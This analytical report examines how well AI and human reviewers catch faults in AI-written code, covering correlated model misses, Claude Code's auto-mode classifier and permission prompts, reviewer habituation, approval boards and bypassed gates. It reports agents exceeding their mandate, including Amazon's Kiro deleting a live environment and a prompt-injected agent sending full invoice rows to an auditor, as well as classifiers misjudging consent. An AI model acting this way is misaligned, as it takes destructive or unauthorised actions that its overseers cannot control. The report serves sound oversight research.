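The formula also supports one argument for AI reviewers, which is that better reviewers can make up for a good deal of similarity between them. If both checkers improve enough to miss only 5% of faults each, about 2.6% of faults get through both, even at r = 0.5. With the miss rate still at 10%, r would have to fall to about 0.18 for the same result.

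### What language models miss together

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports how often two AI reviewers missed the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses is roughly 0.31.

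Using a second model still helped. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two sessions of Claude found 64, but that may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's figures are also rough, because a program decided which comments matched which errors, and Claude's own total ranged from 29 to 56 over three runs.

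An AI reviewer from another company can even make code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that could not run the code returned a final version. When Claude reviewed Codex's work, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Codex reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the review fixed three failing programs but broke thirteen correct ones. Claude working alone did slightly better than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. A reviewer that could only comment, or whose edits had to pass tests, would probably do less damage.

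Studies outside programming also find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Song notes that on one leaderboard in that study, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. The models in these coding experiments are all weaker than the best ones now available, so miss rates have probably fallen since, but the misses may still be just as similar.

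The formula requires a figure for how often both models are wrong. The 60% and 87% can't be used for this because they apply only to questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the two rates separately. For a reviewer, how often both models are wrong matters more, because a missed fault gets through whatever the reviewer was thinking.

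In the Colombian test, a majority vote among fifteen models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%, but the majority sometimes outvoted the models that were right. Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree before a change goes through. This avoids the problem because a single objection blocks the change, but it also blocks more harmless changes. Three independent reviewers that each wrongly block 10% of harmless changes would together block 27%.

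Human reviewers share blind spots too. They learn from the same textbooks, read the same description of the change, and see the same passing tests. Programmers who used Java's search routine overlooked a bug in it for nearly a decade. The best comparison between people and models comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It reports that correlations among human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. These figures concern the size of numerical errors, not missed bugs, and GPT-4o is an old model. Whether human code reviewers vary as much as human forecasters has not yet been measured.

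### Familiar work and reassuring reports

Models may also judge some work too favourably. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that each tended to favour its own output. In nine of twelve pairings of models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the judging model also favoured the other model's output. This bias is difficult to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes how researchers address this problem by using correct labels from models that took no part in the comparison.

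However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If this preference extends to code, an AI reviewer from another company would share it.

AI reviewers also trust other tools too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested eleven model set-ups from four Chinese companies on pairs of functions from real C and C++ projects, one version with a security hole and one with it repaired. In most of the 16,572 audits, the model was given notes like those of a static analyser. Some notes were true, some falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and some raised a false alarm about a check that was there. The model could disprove any false note by reading the function.

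False assurances cut the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The effect varied, and some models that flagged nearly everything hardly changed. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could have found most of the errors earlier but had not checked for them.

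This closely resembles automation bias in people. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims helped in a first trial, but the gain mostly disappeared on new functions. A separate verification step worked better, raising the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions not used to develop the method. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

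### How AI reviewers perform in practice

Teams on live projects rarely know their catch rate, so field studies use substitutes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations. AI agents proposed specific code in 56.6% of their conversations, and people did so in 20.8% of theirs. The study counts a suggestion as adopted if the code's author later changes the same line. This is a fair sign of whether authors respond to suggestions, but an author may change a line for another reason or ignore a correct warning.

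*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help reported a greater number of minor issues but not of serious ones. This is worrying if the review is meant to stop serious harm, although the study concerns people working with AI, not AI reviewing alone.

Experiments can measure both how many faults an AI reviewer catches and how often it blocks good code, because the researchers know where the faults are. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 38% of the planted errors when it also had the original requirements. Only 29% of its comments matched a planted error, but some of the others may have identified real faults that nobody had planted. In the Liu and Gao study, a DeepSeek model without notes caught 45% of the vulnerable functions. Another, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, caught 78% but cleared only 36%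 of the repaired functions, so as a gate it would have blocked nearly two thirds of the repairs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models are too critical of correct code when judging whether it meets its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

Most open-source projects have not followed StrongDM. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for changes written by people. However, a recorded review may not have been careful.

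### What each remedy fixes

Defenders of automated review have several answers to the problem of shared misses, the simplest of which is to use different models. In Song's data, two sessions of Claude shared about 52% of their findings, while Claude and a model from another company shared between 37% and 46%. Adding a second company's model probably lowers r, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that most models make. The results from Xiang and colleagues also suggest giving a reviewer's ability priority over how much it differs from the other models.

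Hidden tests address gaming, but they do not help with cases that nobody thought to test, or with a misreading that appears in both the program and its tests because the same model wrote both.

Deterministic tools, such as static analysers and mutation testing, give the same answer every time, and persuasive comments in the code do not affect their results. They mostly miss faults for which nobody has written a rule, so their misses should overlap less with those of a language model. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, wants a higher bar for production code written by Claude than for human code, and lists automated style rules, tests, daily fuzzing and automated security reviews among the company's safeguards. The Liu and Gao results suggest that a tool that finds a fault should be able to stop the release by itself. If it finds none, the pipeline should not present that result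 to the AI reviewer as grounds for a less strict review, or should at least verify the claim in a separate step.

A proof is the strongest safeguard against two reviewers overlooking the same violation. Once a sound checker has confirmed a property of the code, that result doesn't depend on what either reviewer would have noticed, though the specification may still be wrong.

None of these remedies reliably reveals that the refund limit needs a daily cap, because every AI reviewer works from the same written request. A member of the fraud team may remember the customer who split one large claim into ten small ones last spring. She is less likely to miss the same problems as the models because she knows something that isn't in the request. An engineer who reads only the code and an AI-written summary of it lacks that knowledge, so he will miss much the same problems as the models.

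## How many errors do human approvers catch, and does repetition dull them?

The fraud team's memory of last spring helps only if someone on the team is paying attention when the change arrives. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people stop a harmful action when software asks for their approval. In the largest, people stopped fewer than one in seven harmful actions. They caught a much larger share in smaller experiments, which had more informative prompts and more frequent dangers, so the low figure is not a fixed human limit.

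### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally showed its user a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default on its main subscription plans. In this mode, a language model called a classifier reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment the company cites to support the change.

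Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command as a seeded fault, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text had changed.

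The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
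| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that stopped a command whenever either one rejected it would have caught 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. All 1,053 testers had to answer every prompt in their sessions to add those six catches.

The gain is small mainly because the testers blocked so few commands overall. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. More attentive reviewers who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%.

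The testers' catch rate also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Habituation would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who clicked through quickly saw more prompts, they would be more common in the late group. Ordinary tiredness would also lower the rate, and a break might fix that.

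Habituation can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when repetition could have had little effect.

### What the experiment leaves out

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code and published them in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. Before the data appeared, Anthropic's Cat Wu had already said, in remarks quoted by Willison, that the main risks of auto mode were far below those of the average human reviewer. The design is simple enough for another organisation to repeat, which would be the best way to address this concern.

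The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, and would know which database holds the customers' records. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The net effect of these differences on the result is unclear.

Evidence from real projects also favours the classifier, though less firmly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse even if those users reviewed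 actions well. Also, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

The August article reports catch rates but no false-block rate for either side. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives one for the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

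The second stage achieved that reduction but also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases the company had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

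These figures come from an earlier version of the classifier, so the 0.4% and the 89% don't describe the same system. The false blocks do fairly little harm, because the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time, so people catch some of these dangers in their own work. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Both articles advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

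How many errors a checker catches also depends on the kind of danger. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested automatic checkers on requests that left something unsaid in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well. On requests like this, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of the unauthorized actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%.

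The checkers mostly lacked information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the rule to the request and resubmitted the same actions. In a repeat run without the rule, Claude Code's checker missed 16 of the 24 excessive actions. With the rule, it missed 2, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

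The person who made the request knows whose files the agent may delete. Anthropic's experiment could not measure the value of this knowledge, because its commands were dangerous no matter who ran them and its testers had no projects of their own at risk. When a request is vague, an attentive owner could well do better than the classifier. Writing down whose files the agent may delete would remove much of that advantage, and an owner who approves commands without reading them has no advantage.

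### Why catch rates differ so much

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who do not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because the task asked for neither. But a traveller might welcome the call, so some of the approvals counted as misses may have been sensible.

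In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a danger that a short approval prompt can't reveal. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the only problem is the file's contents.

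Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the harmful requests. Another 20 saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement of what the file contained and where it would go, and they stopped 75.8%. They also took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and blocked more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came simply from having the facts, since volunteers who saw a plain chronological log of events stopped 67.5%. The difference between 67.5% and 75.8% could be due to chance.

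| Experiment | Harmful items per person | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

People did far better where harmful requests were common. Having just refused some requests gives people good reason to read the next one. The experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and prompt wording, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from how rare harmful requests were. But at most companies' approval gates, as in Anthropic's set-up, nearly every request is harmless.

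People who have no reason to expect danger may notice even less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with help from an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, which Li and colleagues attribute to experts watching how the agent worked and paying less attention to what it produced. The study measured unprompted suspicion rather than approval, so it isn't in the table, but it suggests that expertise alone won't make someone a good approver.

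The Yan study also gives a small test of whether fewer prompts restore attention. For another 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself, leaving ten prompts instead of eighteen. The ten included all seven excessive actions, and people blocked 53.9% of these, slightly fewer than the people who saw all eighteen prompts. The difference may be chance, and eighteen prompts may be too few to dull anyone's attention. Still, when a company halves its prompts, people may not read the remaining ones more carefully.

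### Users reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that, outside experiments, Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The contrast does show that users are willing to say no to the agent, so a general reluctance to disagree with a machine doesn't explain why they accept nearly every command. The people who ask for plans may be more careful than average, but a difference this large probably also reflects what users are asked to approve.

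The 97% approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands get through, because that depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, which is more than real users approve. Users could therefore approve 97% of commands whether they review them carefully or not at all. Anthropic calls the figure a sign of reflexive clicking, and its experiment makes that plausible, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. Since users refuse only 3% of commands, they wrongly refuse at most 3%, which limits the harm from false blocks.

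A rejected plan also means something different, because a user may turn it down when she prefers another design or has remembered a requirement, and then ask for a new version. This is useful supervision, and it happens before the agent starts work. In the refund example, this would be a good time to ask for a daily cap. But the 39% doesn't show whether the same user would notice a dangerous step in the plan, because Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in permission prompts.

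Plans are easier to judge, too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval steps and finds that plans and displays of file changes give people the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command without its effects. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so the user would have to open the script to know what she was approving.

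Permission prompts are also more repetitive than plans, since they can come hundreds of times a day and a plan comes once per task. Comparing the 3% and 39% can't separate the effect of repetition from that of information. The Hossain experiment isolates the effect of information, because everyone in it made 12 decisions, and those with more information caught far more. Prompts with too little information would therefore let harmful actions through even if repetition never dulled the approvers.

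A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A tool that treated repeated approvals as a considered preference could grant itself permissions the user had never thought about.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

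Habituation might be weaker for pull requests than for commands, which take seconds to approve, because a pull request takes longer to read and the reviewer's name stays on the decision. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on public projects during 2025. These reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

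The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal stages. Reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of reviews in the first stage and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and most of the other reviews contained only comments. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

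Individual reviewers varied a good deal around the average. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues checked some other explanations. The changes did not get smaller over time, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. Reviewers were also not simply becoming more lenient with everyone. In January they approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones in the same projects, by 30.7% to 37.8%, but by June they approved the AI-written ones more often, by about 10 percentage points.

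The two remaining explanations are habituation, in which reviewers read less carefully because they have seen so many similar changes, and justified trust, in which they approve more because the changes they see have improved. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but still inspect just as closely.

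That argument is weaker than it looks because reviewers write comments largely to point out problems. If later changes had fewer problems, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of them and comment less, and the records would look the same. Nobody recorded how carefully reviewers read the changes.

The AI-written changes may well have improved. The agents received updates during 2025, but a general improvement should appear as an effect of the calendar date, and Yu and colleagues found almost none. Individual reviewers could also have learned to give their agents better instructions, and so received better code as they gained experience, whatever the date. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed the same collection of pull requests and found that many reviewers were also directing the agent. In projects with both AI-written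 and human-written changes, 26% of people's comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones.

Review times don't settle the matter either. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue. The increase is therefore only weak evidence against careless approval, which should be quick.

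Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of habituation in the wording of the comments in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026). They used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so the rise in approval they report is not an independent replication. Their new results give less support to the idea that reviewers habituate. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked for something definite. None of the four declined with experience. Comments also averaged about 17.5 words at both the beginning and the end.

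So reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as specific as before. This fits justified trust quite well, since a careful reader who finds fewer faults would still describe each one properly. It also fits a reviewer who skims most changes and examines a few. The follow-up found that each person's comments became less like their own earlier ones, but the changes had no common direction. This may only mean that people moved on to different kinds of work.

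Other studies show little sign of a general decline in scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding, from their 278,790 review conversations, that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. Chen and Stratton found that reviews drew more comments after firms adopted AI tools. Neither result shows how individual reviewers change as they gain experience, so they could start out more suspicious of AI-written code and become less so later.

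Experienced people may also supervise differently without supervising less. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes Anthropic usage data in which new users of Claude Code interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users, who approve far more in advance, interrupt in about 9%. Resilient Cyber reads this as a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase is. The figures don't show how often users notice a problem in time for an interruption to help.

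In the full collection that Duma and colleagues analysed, 61% of AI-written changes had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed more than half of the rest. Only about 16% had a review from a person. In the projects that had both kinds of change, AI-written changes went unreviewed less often than human-written ones (29% compared with 35%). Duma and colleagues warn against treating a count of reviews as a measure of human oversight, and their category of "human review" includes comments as short as "thanks".

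Records of problems after approval could show which of the two explanations is right. The share of approved changes that later caused trouble should rise with the approval rate if reviewers had stopped reading, and stay level or fall if the code had improved. The collection has no data on later defects, and the follow-up calls this comparison the cleanest test still missing.

Both explanations could be true, and even justified trust carries a risk. After 99 good changes in a row, a reviewer can reasonably spend less time on the hundredth. Fewer harmful changes arrive, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. A company might accept that trade-off for ordinary bugs, but it is a poor one if the gate is meant to stop a rare disaster.

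### Approval boards

Large organisations often add a more formal check, in which a change advisory board must approve a change before release. The board is made up of managers and specialists who usually work outside the team that made the change. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, found in its 2019 report that approval by a board or a senior manager slowed delivery. It found no evidence that a more formal outside approval process was associated with fewer failed changes.

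DORA also suggests how boards could do harm. If approval is slow, teams save up their work and release it in larger batches, where more can go wrong and the cause of a failure is harder to find. DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, supported by automated tests and monitoring. It would keep the board for coordinating teams and for business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to release earlier.

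*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by some of the researchers behind this work, goes further, calling outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). Johnston's company sells software that automates change control, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million changes that 23 banks, insurers and other firms made to their live systems in 2019. The boards that reviewed these changes approved over 90% of the major ones they saw, and some rejected none that year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA questioned how much assurance the boards gave, and suggested that many acted more like "flight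 control", scheduling changes without really checking them.

Other findings in the same review complicate the case against formal gates. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. Firms that made frequent, small releases also did better, as DORA would predict. But firms that relied most on DevOps, the fast, highly automated way of working that DORA's research favours, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA thought its sample was too small to draw a conclusion from this. The FCA also described peer review, which DORA recommends, as prone to human error.

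A high approval rate is weak evidence that an approval board is ineffective, because boards with the same rate can catch very different shares of harmful changes. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes, six of which would cause an incident. If it rejects five changes, including three of the harmful ones, it approves 95% and catches half of the harmful changes. If it rejected five at random, it would still approve 95% but would catch only 5% of the harmful changes on average.

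A board can also prevent harm before it meets, because a team that expects hard questions may run another test, prepare a way to undo the change, or quietly withdraw a bad proposal. The better this works, the fewer changes the board has to reject.

The failure rates have a similar problem. Boards review major changes because those are risky to begin with, so the 3.8% doesn't show whether the rate would have been higher without a board. Workshop participants consulted by the FCA blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

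DORA's comparison is harder to dismiss because it concerns how organisations approve changes in general, but it too is a correlation. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If boards prevent some failures, but firms with many failures are the most likely to set up boards, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation even though boards help. The lack of a correlation could equally mean that boards have no benefit, and they definitely cause delay.

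Emergency changes are the closest thing to a natural experiment on approval boards. Firms shorten the usual approval steps for them, so they should fail more often if those steps prevent many failures. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This suggests that the boards don't prevent many failures, but it isn't decisive, because staff may take special care in an emergency and may not record further trouble as a new incident if one is already open.

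Anyone defending a board that rejected nothing all year would have to show that it led teams to improve, postpone or withdraw changes. A firm that keeps every version of a proposal could check whether it did.

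## How do approval steps come to be bypassed?

A harmful change may never come before a person, even though the company's procedures still list an approval step that should have stopped it. This can happen in five ways, none of which requires anyone to act in bad faith: someone grants a standing permission that is too broad, an agent inherits the permissions of the person who runs it, the company exempts a class of changes from its checks, an emergency procedure becomes the normal one, or someone edits the approval step itself.

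### Standing permissions that cover too much

Claude Code users who are tired of approving similar commands can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Permission checks were switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

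Most of these rules are very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. Python runs whatever script it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. By subtraction, only about 1.5% of users wrote just narrower rules. Someone who writes a rule for Python probably has a particular script in mind, such as a test, but the rule also covers every script the agent writes later.

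A company's official approval procedure can differ from what individual developers do. Its policy might require a developer to approve each command, and an auditor who checked the standard settings would find that rule in place. Yet nearly half the developers might have exempted their own agents from it.

The figures don't measure how much harm this causes. Some of the sessions with checks switched off may have run in isolated test environments, where a destructive command can do little damage. Anthropic also published the figures to support its move to auto mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. A developer who returns to manual approval for a risky job, intending to check every command, may therefore find that an old rule is approving them automatically.

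### Permissions an agent inherits

A person who writes an allow-rule has at least made a decision about the agent. But an agent can also have permissions that nobody decided to give it, because it runs under the account of whoever started it.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, of an outage of this kind at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need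 it. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, and one called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

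In both accounts, the engineer's permissions were broad enough for the agent to take down a live system, but the accounts differ on whether it matters that an agent was using them. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But companies often give staff wider permissions than their work requires and rely on them not to use the excess. An engineer about to delete a live system would usually hesitate or ask a colleague. When an agent acts under the engineer's role, that informal check is lost unless the agent has to request authorisation first. Kiro's request for authorisation should have provided this check, and Amazon did not explain in its reply whether the engineer had approved the deletion or switched the requests off.

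AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits well with Amazon's claim of user error, since a company that discovers a role with overly broad permissions has good reason to add a second approver, though The Decoder sees a tension between the two. More usefully, The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by agents.

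A separate dispute began in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report about an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell. According to that report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and publicly denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference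 before a meeting.

Amazon does seem to have tightened approvals in another way. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, during which two people had to review any code change. This rule applied to every engineer, whether or not they used AI tools, so the documents and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. Whether Amazon ever planned the narrower rule about senior engineers remains disputed.

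The same documents trace the outage of 5 March, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, to a change that someone released without formal approval. Amazon's software therefore did not enforce the approval process. In Jarmak's terms, a step that a change can skip is not an effective gate, however many reviewers the company assigns to it.

### Changes exempt from the usual checks

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike had a staged release procedure that would probably have limited the damage, but this kind of update was exempt from it.

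CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on customers' computers. New versions of the program went through automated and manual testing. CrowdStrike then released them in stages, first on its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, gave the program new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike checked these updates with an automated tool called the Content Validator, then sent them out without a staged release. The company stresses that they are configuration data, not code, and are meant to respond quickly to new threats.

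CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the program and a template that the company introduced in February 2024 to detect a new type of attack. The template's definition listed 21 values for the program to examine, but the program supplied only 20. The twelve automated test cases did not reveal the problem because each had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so the program never looked for the missing value. The first four updates based on the template also used a wildcard there, and they worked.

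On 19 July, a new update required a specific value in the 21st position. The Content Validator checked the update against a definition that incorrectly specified 21 values, and passed it. The program supplied only 20. On customers' machines, it tried to read the 21st value and read memory beyond the end of the list. The program crashed, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

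CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

A human approver would probably have let this update through. It matched the template's definition, the validator had passed it, and four similar updates had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike gives much the same reasons for releasing it. A staged release would have worked better, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the fault beforehand. The first small group of machines would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the update before it reached the rest. The company has since introduced staged releases for this content, added a check that the numbers of values match, and given customers more control over when and where they receive updates.

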